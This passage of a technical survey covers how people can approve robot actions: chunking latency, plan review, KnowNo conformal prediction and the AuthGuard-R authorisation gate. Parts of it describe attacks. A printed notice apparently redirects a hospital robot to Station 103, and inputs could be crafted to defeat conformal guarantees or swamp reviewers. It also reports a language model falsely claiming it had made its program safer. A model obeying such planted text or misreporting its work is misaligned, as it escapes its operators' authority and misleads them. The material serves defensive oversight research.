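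In designs that already use words, such as π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2, a person could review single subtasks if each lasts long enough. The planner could also decide when to ask a person. Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* reports that Google introduced a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, to test whether robots refuse a risky action or ask a person for help. Asking only about doubtful steps would take less time than 61 approvals, but the person would never be asked about an unsafe step that the planner judged safe.

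A person can influence joint targets and actuator commands only by setting limits in advance, for example on speed or grip force, and by stopping or correcting a movement that has already begun. If a plate starts to slip during one of the 61 actions, the fingers must tighten before anyone could answer a question about it.

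## Real-time chunking and the cost of waiting

Even without a human reviewer, a robot may have to wait for its model to compute the next movement. These waits usually last a few hundred milliseconds at most, far less than a human approval takes, and researchers have measured how they affect speed and success. Some robots avoid stopping by computing the next movement while carrying out the current one, but this works only for short delays.

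### Why models produce chunks

Large VLAs are too slow to compute every motion command separately. The robots in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) need a new command every 20 milliseconds. Physical Intelligence's π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, takes 46 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card to process its inputs, before it generates any motion. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds even after researchers had optimised it for speed.

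A model can keep up by producing many commands in one pass, as an action chunk. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives the company's chunk size as 50 actions, or one second of movement. Chunks also make the movement more consistent. A model that chose a new action every 20 milliseconds might start to reach round the left side of a bowl and then switch to the right.

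Robots often execute only part of a chunk before replacing it. Executing more of it delays their response to anything new, but executing less makes them switch more often between chunks that may not fit together.

### Stopping to compute, or computing on the move

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out its current chunk of actions, stops, and waits for the next one. Physical Intelligence originally ran π0 and π0.5 this way, so each chunk started from rest. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes a model that takes about 150 milliseconds per chunk, which makes a robot running at 20 Hz stand still for three steps after every eight it executes. In Chen's simulations, robots that stopped to compute spent 27% to 55% of their steps halted.

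In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot finishes the current one. The robot never has to stop, but the two chunks may conflict. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm has already started over the obstacle, so switching would jerk it in a new direction. Averaging the two chunks would make the change gentler, but the averaged path could run into the obstacle.

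### How real-time chunking joins two chunks

Physical Intelligence's real-time chunking (RTC) makes each new chunk of actions continue the movement the robot has already begun. With π0.5, a chunk has 50 actions, and the model and network together take about 120 milliseconds, which is enough time for the robot to perform about six actions.

1. The robot executes the first 25 actions of its current chunk. The model takes the latest camera images and starts computing a new chunk. The 25 actions left in the old chunk cover the same half-second as the first 25 of the new one.
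2. The algorithm estimates how long the computation will take, using the longest of the last ten delays. Here it expects six actions.
3. It fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to the old chunk's values, because the robot will have executed those by the time the new chunk is ready.
4. It pulls the next 19 actions towards the old chunk, strongly at first and then less and less, so the model can increasingly adapt them to the new images.
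5. The model generates the last 25 actions without any pull, since the old chunk contains nothing for that period.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to its seventh action and continues.

A weight between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the pull. It is 1 for the six fixed actions and 0 for the last 25. For those in between, with the actions numbered from 0, the weight of action *i* is

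weight = c × (eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1), where c = (25 − *i*) / 20

This gives 0.88 for action 6, 0.19 for action 15 and about 0.001 for action 24.

RTC applies the pull while π0.5 generates a chunk. The model starts with random numbers, which its network turns into a movement in five steps. At each step, RTC estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and multiplies the differences by the weights. It then calculates a change to the current numbers that would reduce these weighted differences, and adds it to the change the network makes. Black and colleagues limit the size of RTC's change because large corrections made the chunks unstable. They compare the method to inpainting, in which software fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest.

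RTC needs no retraining, but it raises the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

### Candles, cables and added delay

Black and colleagues first tested RTC on 12 simulated tasks with movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. The commands set forces, so the simulated machines could not hold a position while they waited. The researchers compared RTC with three other asynchronous methods. One switched to each new chunk without regard to the previous one, another averaged overlapping chunks, and the third sampled many chunks and chose the best fit. RTC handled the delay best as it rose from zero to four actions. Averaging did badly even with no delay.

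The researchers then used π0.5 to control a two-armed robot. Its six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They compared RTC with synchronous execution and two versions of averaging, at the normal delay and with 100 or 200 milliseconds added. In total, the robot made 480 attempts over 28 hours.

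The main measure was throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. RTC had the highest throughput at every delay, but its lead was statistically significant only with added delay. Adding 200 milliseconds did not slow RTC down, while synchronous execution became steadily slower. With either added delay, averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

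RTC finished tasks sooner even when the researchers excluded the synchronous robot's waiting time, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. It had a large advantage in lighting the candle, the only task that did not allow another try. Physical Intelligence attributes the difference to the pauses, which change how the robot moves and do not occur in the model's training data.

These are the developer's own results, with ten attempts for each combination of task, method and delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared RTC with other methods on simulated manipulation tasks, using a smaller model called SmolVLA. RTC's success rate fell from about 75% with no delay to about 20% with a delay of 20 actions, which would be 400 milliseconds at 50 Hz. A method that corrected each action using the latest observation still succeeded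 about 58% of the time. RTC's tolerance of delay therefore depends on the model and the task.

Such delays are realistic. Agouzoul estimates that a robot using a slow cloud server over a 4G connection would wait 273 milliseconds for each chunk, or 13 actions at 50 Hz.

*VLASH* (2025) objects that RTC's extra computation makes the observation behind each chunk even older. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed that computation by simulating delays during training, so that the model learned to continue from actions already under way. On a robot that made espresso and built cardboard boxes, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. Success and speed were about the same as with the original RTC, and both versions were faster than synchronous execution.

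### How long a robot takes to react

A robot can move smoothly and still react late. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures reaction time from a sudden event to the robot's response. This time depends on when the event occurs in the robot's cycle, because the robot can't respond until it has taken another image and computed a chunk from it.

Because an event can happen at any point in the cycle, Lu and colleagues treat reaction time as uniformly distributed, with every value between the shortest and the longest equally likely. These limits depend on two quantities. The time to first action, *L*, runs from sending an observation to receiving the first action computed from it. The execution time, *E*, is the number of actions the robot executes per chunk (its execution horizon) multiplied by the time per action.

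| Execution | Shortest reaction | Longest reaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | *L* | *L* + *E* | *L* + *E*/2 |
| Synchronous | *L* | 2*L* + *E* | 1.5*L* + *E*/2 |

On an RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card, π0.5 had a time to first action of 303 milliseconds. At 30 Hz, a robot that executes ten actions per chunk takes 333 milliseconds to execute each chunk. Its reaction time in asynchronous execution ranges from 303 to 637 milliseconds and averages 470. In synchronous execution, it ranges from 303 to 940 milliseconds and averages 622.

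Suppose the asynchronous robot is reaching for a cup and somebody pushes the cup 10 milliseconds after the robot takes an image. The robot takes its next image 333 milliseconds after the first, and the chunk based on it arrives at 637 milliseconds, so the robot starts to respond 627 milliseconds after the push. If the push had come 10 milliseconds before the next image, the robot would have started to respond after 313 milliseconds.

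Computing while moving therefore saves only half of *L* on average, or about 152 milliseconds here. The paper's method, FASTER, shortens *L* itself. π0.5 normally refines a whole chunk in ten steps before sending any of it. FASTER finishes the first action in one step and sends it while the model refines the rest. This lowered the average reaction time on the same card to 372 milliseconds. A better graphics card made more difference, since the ordinary asynchronous method averaged 130 milliseconds on an RTX 4090.

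Lu and colleagues also trained a robot arm to play table tennis. With synchronous execution, the arm failed to respond to incoming balls. With ordinary asynchronous execution or the training-based version of RTC, it began its swing too late to turn the racket properly. FASTER did best on both graphics cards.

### Adding a person to the delay

Having a reviewer approve every chunk would add the reviewer's response time to *L*. If that time equaled the average driver takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the synchronous robot in the example would take between 3.0 and 6.4 seconds to react, with an average of 4.7. It would move only about a tenth of the time.

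RTC couldn't hide the delay from human review. The robot needs enough queued actions to keep moving until the next chunk arrives, and the algorithm allows a delay of at most half a chunk. For π0.5, that is 25 actions, or 500 milliseconds. The model and network already take about 120 milliseconds, which leaves the person 380 milliseconds, too little for a review.

A developer could train a model to produce longer chunks, but the later actions in each chunk would be based on older information. Chen points out that a chunk is a plan that begins when the robot takes the image, not when the chunk is ready. *FlashVLA* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch between the state the model observed and the robot's state when the actions reach it. This mismatch grows as the model predicts further ahead.

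Human approval would make this mismatch much larger. If the model takes 120 milliseconds and the reviewer 2.72 seconds, the first action relies on an image that is 2.84 seconds old. By the end of a one-second chunk, the image is about 3.8 seconds old.

In one of Chen's simulated tests, the target moved at 6 centimetres per second. The robot that stopped to compute succeeded in 40% of 120 attempts, compared with 48% for the one that kept moving. That gap is small for that number of attempts, but the moving robot also had more successes in the same time, and that difference was statistically significant. The target moves less than a centimetre during a 150-millisecond computation, but it would move 16 centimetres during a 2.72-second review, so a gripper following the approved chunk would miss it.

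A live video feed might show the reviewer that the target has moved, but it would not update the chunk. The robot could fix this by taking a new image after the approval and recomputing the chunk, but nobody would have approved the new chunk. The reviewer can approve the goal of picking up the cup and leave the movement to the robot, or approve a particular movement that may no longer suit the scene.

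### Motion that can pause and motion that cannot

None of this matters much if nothing changes during the wait. An arm holding a cup above an empty table can usually hold still for ten seconds or ten minutes. In Chen's tests with stationary objects, π0.5 succeeded 95.8% of the time when it stopped to compute and 95.0% when it kept moving, so the pauses mainly added time. On real robots, Lu and colleagues found that synchronous execution also did worse at picking up drinks and folding towels. But their robot paused between all its chunks, whereas a reviewer might need only one pause before the arm starts to reach.

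A motion can be paused if the robot can reach a safe stop and stay there until the person answers. A safe stop leaves the robot, its load and the people nearby out of danger. A practical test is to ask what would happen if the person never answered.

A robot can have time to wait at one point in a task but not at another. A robot that is about to light a candle can wait with an unlit match in its gripper. Once it has struck the match, it can't wait long, because the flame keeps burning towards the gripper.

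| Situation | During a wait of 2.72 seconds | When a person could still approve |
|---|---|---|
| Arm holding a cup over an empty table | The cup stays where it is | Before any further movement |
| Arm pouring water | The water keeps flowing | Before the arm tilts the jug |
| Arm catching a ball | The ball arrives or falls | Before somebody throws it |
| Humanoid in the middle of a stride | The robot must keep balancing | While it stands in a stable position |
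| Car at 50 km/h | The car travels about 38 metres | Before it sets off |

Some of these motions can still end safely if the robot first carries out another manoeuvre. A pouring arm can tilt the jug back, and a car can brake or pull over. The robot has to start this manoeuvre without waiting for the reviewer, and completing it takes time.

Stopping is especially difficult for a robot that balances. Cutting the power normally brings a fixed industrial arm to a harmless standstill, but it makes a walking humanoid fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid's safe state is standing upright under active control, and the paper finds no established way to certify that such a robot will reach it. The International Organization for Standardization's planned safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, *Robotics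 — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes software that estimates whether a backup controller could still bring the robot to a stable position from its current state. During a fast run, a sharp turn or a jump, the controller may be unable to do so. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing the robot to stop upright in such cases can be worse than a controlled fall. In simulation, its method brought a Unitree G1 humanoid to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. Pausing a humanoid mid-movement for human approval would require the same kind of controller, so the safest time to ask is before the robot leaves a stable stance.

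## Plans shown to a person before the robot moves

A robot that has not started moving can usually wait for an answer, so plan approval avoids the timing problem that rules out approving action chunks. But it works only if the person can understand the plan well enough to find mistakes and the robot then follows it.

### Correcting a behaviour tree in words

A behaviour tree is a robot's plan drawn as a branching diagram. The branches end in actions, such as closing the gripper, or conditions, such as whether the cup is on the table. The nodes above them set the order. A sequence node runs its branches one after another and stops if one fails, while a fallback node tries the next branch only if the previous one fails. A signal called a tick travels down from the root, and each node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A tree for fetching a cup might send the robot to the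 cupboard if the table is empty, and a person could see that in the diagram without reading code.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani (2025), in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning*, generated behaviour trees from a single video of somebody doing a task and let people correct them by speaking. The video analysis finds the moments when the moving object slows down or changes direction, and records where it is relative to the other object. The robot later moves through the same positions, including any that the camera got wrong. Correction works as follows:

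1. The software translates each position into three labels: the nearest named point on the other object, whether the moving object is above, touching or below that point, and its rotation to the nearest 45 degrees.
2. The user reads the tree on a screen and says what should change.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the tree, and the software repairs any errors in its structure.
4. The user reads the new version and then asks for another change, restores the previous version or sends the plan to the robot.
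5. The software turns the labels back into numbers, and the robot moves.

In a pilot test, the video analysis placed a jug's spout below the rim of a glass, and the robot knocked the jug into the glass. After the user asked it to pour without touching the glass, the model changed "below" to "above" and the robot poured successfully.

Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then tried the system. They all started from the same plan, in which the robot wiped only the top part of a tray with a sponge, and had to change it so that the robot cleaned the whole surface. All ten ended up with a plan that worked, after an average of 2.4 requests each. Three people needed only one request and three needed four.

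Users rated four of the 24 rewrites as partly satisfactory and three as unsatisfactory. They noticed that the original plan had the robot holding the sponge above the tray at some points, and that the model had left out some changes they wanted and added others nobody had requested. After an unsatisfactory rewrite, they could go back to the previous version and rephrase the request.

The user has to check the rewritten plan, because a clear request can still produce the wrong change. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model 20 requests to pour more or less water, and it handled 17 correctly. When asked to leave "a little less space in the glass", it reduced the pouring angle, which would leave more space.

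The study shows that people can repair a short plan for a familiar task. It did not measure what share of errors they would miss, because the researchers did not plant errors and count how many the users found. The trees contained only grasps and arm movements in a fixed order, with no conditions, and the users had no simulator. Merlo and colleagues expect larger trees to be harder for non-experts to understand.

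### One approver for several robots

With several robots, the plan also has to divide up the work. In *Conversational Language Models for Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Coordination* (Hunt, Godfrey and Soorati, 2024), two small wheeled robots carry bins around a conference venue to collect rubbish. A language model writes each robot's messages in a shared chat, where the robots propose routes and point out each other's mistakes. When they agree on a plan, they call a human supervisor, who accepts it or asks for changes. Once the supervisor accepts, the robots drive off, using laser sensors to avoid collisions, and the supervisor can still interrupt them.

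The robots follow a list of rooms that the software extracts from the chat. In the paper's shortened example, the supervisor accepts a plan in which the robot Alice goes through the eating area and Hallway 4, but the list printed underneath sends Alice through a conference room and Hallway 1. This may only be a mistake in the figure, but in a working system the same mismatch would send the robot along a route the supervisor had not approved. Showing the supervisor the extracted list would prevent this. The paper describes a demonstration and does not test how well supervisors review plans.

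Other systems ask a person less often, or not at all. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes RoCo, in which robot arms approve each other's plans. In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each robot's language model checks whether the robot can do its assigned task. In simulated tests, the system called the human supervisor only if a robot and the central planner disagreed about a reassignment, and the supervisor could answer only once, with "yes" or "no". The system's success rate was 4.76% better than that of existing methods, but this figure does not isolate the effect of the human answers.

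A single approver can become a bottleneck. If each robot needs a new plan every five minutes and each review takes 30 seconds, ten robots take up all of one person's time. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) found no measurements of how the mental load of different kinds of intervention grows with team size in any of the systems it surveyed.

### KnowNo: asking only when several steps are plausible

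*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that makes a robot ask for help only when it can't narrow its next step down to one option. For example, someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question.

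These probabilities are unreliable on their own, because a language model can give a wrong option a high probability. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off based on how the model did on earlier examples with known answers. If exactly one option reaches the cut-off, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose we want the correct step to reach the cut-off at least 80% of the time, and we have nine examples (the numbers are invented). For each example, we subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct step from 1 to get an error score. In order, the nine scores are

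0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

With *N* examples and an allowed failure rate of ε, the method picks the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The cut-off is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other three options 0.15 between them, both bowls reach the cut-off and the robot asks which one to use. If the person instead says "the plastic bowl" and the model gives that option 0.90, the robot goes ahead without asking.

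The 80% comes from ranking the new task's error score among those of the nine examples. If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places, so it has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, the correct step reaches the cut-off. This holds however poor the model is, but the robot asks more questions with a poorer model. In tests at the same target, it needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2-L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

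The simple version of the guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples. To make it hold for one particular set with 99% probability, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter setting. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step at which the model was least confident in the correct answer, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but it had been told only some of them. When it could ask for help, the robot had a correct plan 76% of the time over 50 trials, compared with a target of 75% and a rate of 41% without help. However, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. The researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so these rates may overstate how often a robot would ask in ordinary use.

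A target of 75% allows one plan in four to be wrong. In some of those cases, the person sees several options, notices that none is right and stops the robot. In others, the only option that reaches the cut-off is wrong, and the robot acts on it without asking anyone.

The guarantee of task completion also depends on four assumptions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, independently of one another.
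- The person gives the correct answer when asked.
- The text given to the model describes the objects in the scene correctly.
- The robot can carry out the chosen step.

Later planners have kept the assumption about where the tasks come from. One of them is *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the language model for this kind of planning. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), an unsure robot first has its team choose their next steps again in a different order, and asks a human operator only if that fails. The robots start moving once the whole plan is ready, which assumes that their surroundings are known and don't change.

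### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Conformal prediction requires the calibration examples and new cases to be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. A request written to deceive the model breaks this condition because the attacker does not pick it at random from the source of the calibration examples, so the ranking argument no longer applies.

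A limited change in the inputs weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a lower bound on the chance that the correct answer is still included:

chance ≥ 1 − ε − *d* − 1/(*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of calibration examples and *d* is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new sources assign to the same event. With a target of 85% and 400 examples, the guarantee falls to just under 75% at a distance of 0.10, and no guarantee remains at 0.85. An attacker can push *d* close to 1 by sending only kinds of requests that don't appear in the examples.

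The real success rate may be higher than the bound. In *C-GRPO*'s tests, the rate stayed well above the bound even when the model moved from school mathematics to much harder science questions. But those questions weren't chosen to defeat the method, as an attacker's would be.

Robust versions of conformal prediction add a safety margin. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes one that enlarges the prediction set to allow for a change up to a preset limit. Larger sets would mean more questions in KnowNo, and the guarantee would still fail if the attacker exceeded the limit.

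An attacker could exploit KnowNo by making the model confident in the wrong step, so that the robot never asks for help. The printed notice that redirected the hospital robot to Station 103 might do this, since it would leave only one destination that looked correct. An attacker could also make many steps look plausible, so that the robot keeps asking until the person stops reading the questions carefully.

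KnowNo also defines success as doing what the user intends, so it does not protect against a malicious user. If a harmful request is clearly worded, the robot may have no reason to ask for clarification.

### What an approved plan leaves open

Suppose a person approves the plan "carry the kettle to the table". The robot will pick up the kettle from the counter, take it across the kitchen and set it down, but the plan leaves much undecided.

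| Left open | What the robot still has to settle |
|---|---|
| Identity | Which kettle, if there are two, and whether it holds boiling water |
| Force | How tightly to grip the handle and how hard to set the kettle down |
| Speed | How fast to walk and turn without spilling |
| Path | Which way round the chairs, and how close to people |
| Surprises | What to do if the handle slips or somebody gets in the way |

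A more detailed plan doesn't necessarily settle these questions. In Merlo and colleagues' pilot test, the original tray-cleaning plan labelled two of the sponge's positions "below", but the second was lower, and there the robot pressed on the tray with more than 60 newtons. A simple spring with the arm's medium stiffness of 1,500 newtons per metre would press with 30 newtons if its target were 2 centimetres below a hard surface and 60 if it were 4 centimetres below, but a person reading the plan would see the same word for both depths.

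In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment, a robot picked up objects and put them in a drawer or the right bin, among other tasks. It had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, so roughly one correct plan in eight failed during execution. For the toy food, the gap was only two percentage points.

Suppose the robot is carrying the full kettle at 0.8 metres per second when a child steps into its path, 1.5 metres ahead. Without braking, it would reach the child in about 1.9 seconds. If it slows down at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.32 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within about 1.5 seconds. A person with the average driver's takeover time of 2.72 seconds would respond after the collision. Braking harder would shorten the stopping distance but might spill boiling water on the child.

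Approving the plan was reasonable, and its six words are just as accurate with the child in the way. But the person never decided what the robot should do about a child. If the plan had been a behaviour tree with conditions, they could have approved a response to this along with the rest of the plan. The tree might check at every tick whether the path is clear and, if not, make the robot slow down, stop and hold the kettle level. It would still cover only the surprises that somebody had thought of, and it would work only if the robot's sensors detected the child in time.

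### When the robot changes its plan

When a robot carrying a kettle to the table stops because a child is sitting on the floor, it may have time to ask its supervisor whether to wait, go round the other side of the table or put the kettle back on the counter. If it needs approval for every change of plan, it will interrupt the supervisor most often in busy homes, where things keep changing. But if it never has to ask, the original approval may soon have little to do with what it is doing. It might take the kettle through a room where other children are playing, even though "carry the kettle to the table" would still describe the task.

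One compromise is for the person to approve limits along with the plan. The robot could change its route within the kitchen without asking, but would need new approval to enter another room, use a different kettle or put the kettle anywhere other than the table or the counter. Choosing those limits is difficult. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, treats as an open problem when a team of robots should revise a plan and when it should return the plan to the supervisor. It suggests basing the decision on safety, progress and whether the task is still feasible.

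The robot also has to follow the limits each time it replans. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, argue that an instruction typed into a planner's chat loses influence as newer messages pile up. In their system, the supervisor instead fills in a form, for instance to bar a robot with a low battery from further jobs. The software checks the form and places the instruction at the start of every later planning prompt, where the planner cannot change or delete it.

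Tests of nine language models on eight simulated planning problems gave mixed results. In one problem, an important task lay in a sealed room that no robot could enter. Four models that had scored zero on it scored between 0.50 and 0.75 when the instruction was placed at the top of every prompt. But when an urgent task appeared partway through, two models that had scored 0.80 fell to 0.17 and zero, which shows that an instruction in every prompt may still fail to control the plan. The models in the comparison group received no correction, so these scores cannot show whether a form works better than an ordinary typed message.

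### Simulation and previews

A simulation can show a reviewer some details that a written plan omits, particularly the arm's path and speed. In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to program a robot arm by describing tasks to a language model. Everyone could replay the arm's movement in a 3D simulation. One group also had automatic checks for collisions, fast joints, dangerous gripper movements, excessive use of space and places where the arm could trap a hand.

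The group with the checks produced better programs in two of the three tasks, scoring 6.8 and 6.7 out of 10, compared with 5.6 and 5.4 for the group with only the simulation. The difference in the third task was not statistically significant. The scores were based on the same five checks, so the group that had them could see and correct the faults that would lower its score. Still, the simulation-only group could watch the movements and left more of those faults in place, which suggests that seeing a movement does not guarantee that a person will recognise what is wrong with it.

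The checks could also replace the person's judgment. One participant admitted pressing the button for an automatic fix without analysing the problem, and planned to press it again if the first fix didn't work.

Reading the program's description would have been a poor substitute for the simulation. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues put the safety rules in the language model's instructions and asked it to check its own programs. The model often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety even though the resulting motion was still unsafe.

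A preview is most reliable when the robot will repeat exactly what the reviewer saw. In *RoboCritics*, the software sends the arm the joint positions from the checked simulation. A VLA computes its motion from new camera images as it moves, so a simulated run shows only one way the task might unfold. The simulated scene in *RoboCritics* was also static. A preview of the kettle task in such a scene could show the robot passing too close to a chair, but it would not include a child who walks in afterwards. To cover such cases, the simulation would have to add people at different points along the route and show the reviewer how the robot responds.

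## AuthGuard-R and extra approval for risky actions

A robot can work within limits that a person approved in advance and request further approval only before riskier actions. AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava proposed in September 2026, does this with a signed mission and extra approvers. It is meant to stop physically safe but unauthorised actions, such as the hospital robot's detour to Station 103 after it read a printed notice.

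### A signed mission and two gates

AuthGuard-R treats the language model as an untrusted source of suggestions. The model can propose how to do a task but can't expand what the robot is allowed to do.

1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. This names the robot, lists the actions, objects and regions it may use, and sets numerical limits, an expiry time and the rules for extra approval. If the request is ambiguous, such as "bring the package to the office", the software asks which package and which office.
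2. The operator checks the mission and signs it with a cryptographic key. Any later change would make the signature invalid.
3. The language model proposes an action. The software converts it into a standard form, with fields for the object, the destination and so on, and records where each value came from. It rejects the action if a required field is missing or ambiguous.
4. The authorisation gate compares the action with the mission. The gate is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. It rejects an action outside the mission and asks for more approvers if an action inside the mission has too few.
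5. A separate safety gate checks for physical dangers such as collisions and excessive speed.
6. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

The record of sources matters because sources have different permissions. Camera input can show that a corridor is blocked, but only the operator or an authorised supervisor can change the destination, so text captured by the camera from a wall is not allowed to change it.

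### How many people have to approve

The number of approvals depends on a risk score, ρ, for the action in its current circumstances:

approvals needed = 1 if ρ < τ₁; 2 if τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂; *t* if ρ ≥ τ₂

τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds, and *t* is the number of people who must agree out of a larger authorised group. In Chepuri and Srivastava's examples, driving along a public corridor needs one operator's approval, entering a restricted area needs approval from an operator and a supervisor, and handling hazardous material may need approval from *t* people.

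The hospital mission allows the robot to carry one package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, using the public corridor. Suppose the hospital sets the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 (the thresholds and scores in this example are invented). Driving along the corridor scores 0.1, so the operator's approval is enough. If the mission also included a stop in a restricted storeroom with a score of 0.5, the robot would wait outside until a supervisor agreed.

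The gate rejects the diversion to Station 103 before the approval rule applies, because that station is not in the mission. Extra approvers cannot change this. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new version of the mission.

A supervisor's approval should cover only one action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one storeroom does not let the robot enter others. The language model can't lower the risk score by describing an action more mildly, because the software calculates the score from the standard form. But each hospital must decide how to combine the action, place, object, force and effect on privacy into that score. If a hospital scores entering the storeroom at 0.2, the request won't reach the supervisor.

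### What the preliminary test covered

The language models accepted 109 diversions in the 240 trials, and the gate rejected all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 23 in 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B accepted 86 in 120. The gate therefore worked equally well for the model that was easier to mislead.

A working program should score perfectly here, because each action differed from the mission in something the gate compares. A smaller test shows more clearly what the gate adds. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that broke no physical safety rule. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, while the two gates together rejected them all and still accepted seven legitimate actions. Seven is too few to estimate how often the scheme would block real work.

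In one case during development, the gate accepted a return to base that nobody intended. The robot was supposed to return only if its battery was low, but the mission did not include that condition. Once the researchers added it, the gate rejected the same action. An operator who signs a mission therefore has to notice what is missing from it, which is harder than spotting a wrong destination.

The tests used no robot or full simulator, and they did not cover long tasks, replanning when the surroundings change, or feedback from the motors. The researchers expect that supervisors' response time may be the longest delay in the system, but they did not measure it. The gate also cannot correct a faulty position estimate. If the estimate places the robot in Room 101 when it is actually in Room 103, the gate may approve the right action in the wrong room.

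### Which actions can wait for a person

An action is a good candidate for approval if it is rare and hard to undo, the robot can wait safely, and the reviewer can see what makes it right or wrong. The table gives rough judgements for a service robot in a hospital or home.

| Action | Frequency | Can anyone undo it? | Can the robot wait safely? | Can the reviewer see what matters? | Practical approval |
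|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a room | A few times per task | The robot can leave, but may already have disturbed someone | Yes, outside the door | Usually, with a camera view and a reason | Before entry |
| Unlocking a door | Occasional | Only until somebody goes through | Usually, but not if someone must get out | Yes, if the view shows who is there | Before unlocking, except in an emergency |
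| Starting a recording | Occasional | Not reliably, as copies may remain | Yes | Yes, if told who will be filmed and who gets the file | Before recording |
| Handing over medicine | A few times per round | Not after the patient swallows it | Usually | Only with the patient's identity, the dose and earlier doses | Before release |
| Using a blade | One task, many small movements | Not if it cuts a person | Before cutting starts | At first, but a hand may appear later | Before the task, with an automatic stop |
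| Exceeding a force limit | Rare if planned, sudden on contact | Damage may be permanent | Only before a planned push | Poorly, as force barely shows on camera | Before a planned push only |
| Correcting balance | Continuous | Not if the robot falls on someone | No | No | None |

Entering a room, unlocking a door and starting a recording are the easiest actions to hold for approval, because each has a clear beginning and a wheeled robot can stand still while somebody decides. A reviewer asked to approve "Unlock door 4" also needs to see who is waiting outside. A fire alarm should release an emergency exit without approval.

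*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) sorts robot actions into three tiers: reversible, such as opening a door; partly reversible, such as giving non-critical medication; and irreversible, such as making a surgical incision. Irreversible actions need fresh consent from a person. But reversibility is harder to judge than it seems, because an action that can be undone may have consequences that can't. For example, a confused patient may walk out into the street before anyone closes the door.

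Handing over medicine is worth a pause because the robot can hold on to the package and the mistake may be serious. Haklidir describes a patient who agrees to "daily care assistance" from one robot, which passes the job to a second and then a third. Three hours later, the third robot is about to give the medicine. A score decides whether to ask the patient again:

score = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of the consent + 0.2 × length of the chain + 0.2 × ambiguity

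Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. With values of 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.495, which is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead. Nobody has calibrated these weights, but the example shows that it matters whom the robot asks, because a second member of staff can confirm the dose but only the patient can say that they no longer want it. AuthGuard-R's formula does not account for this.

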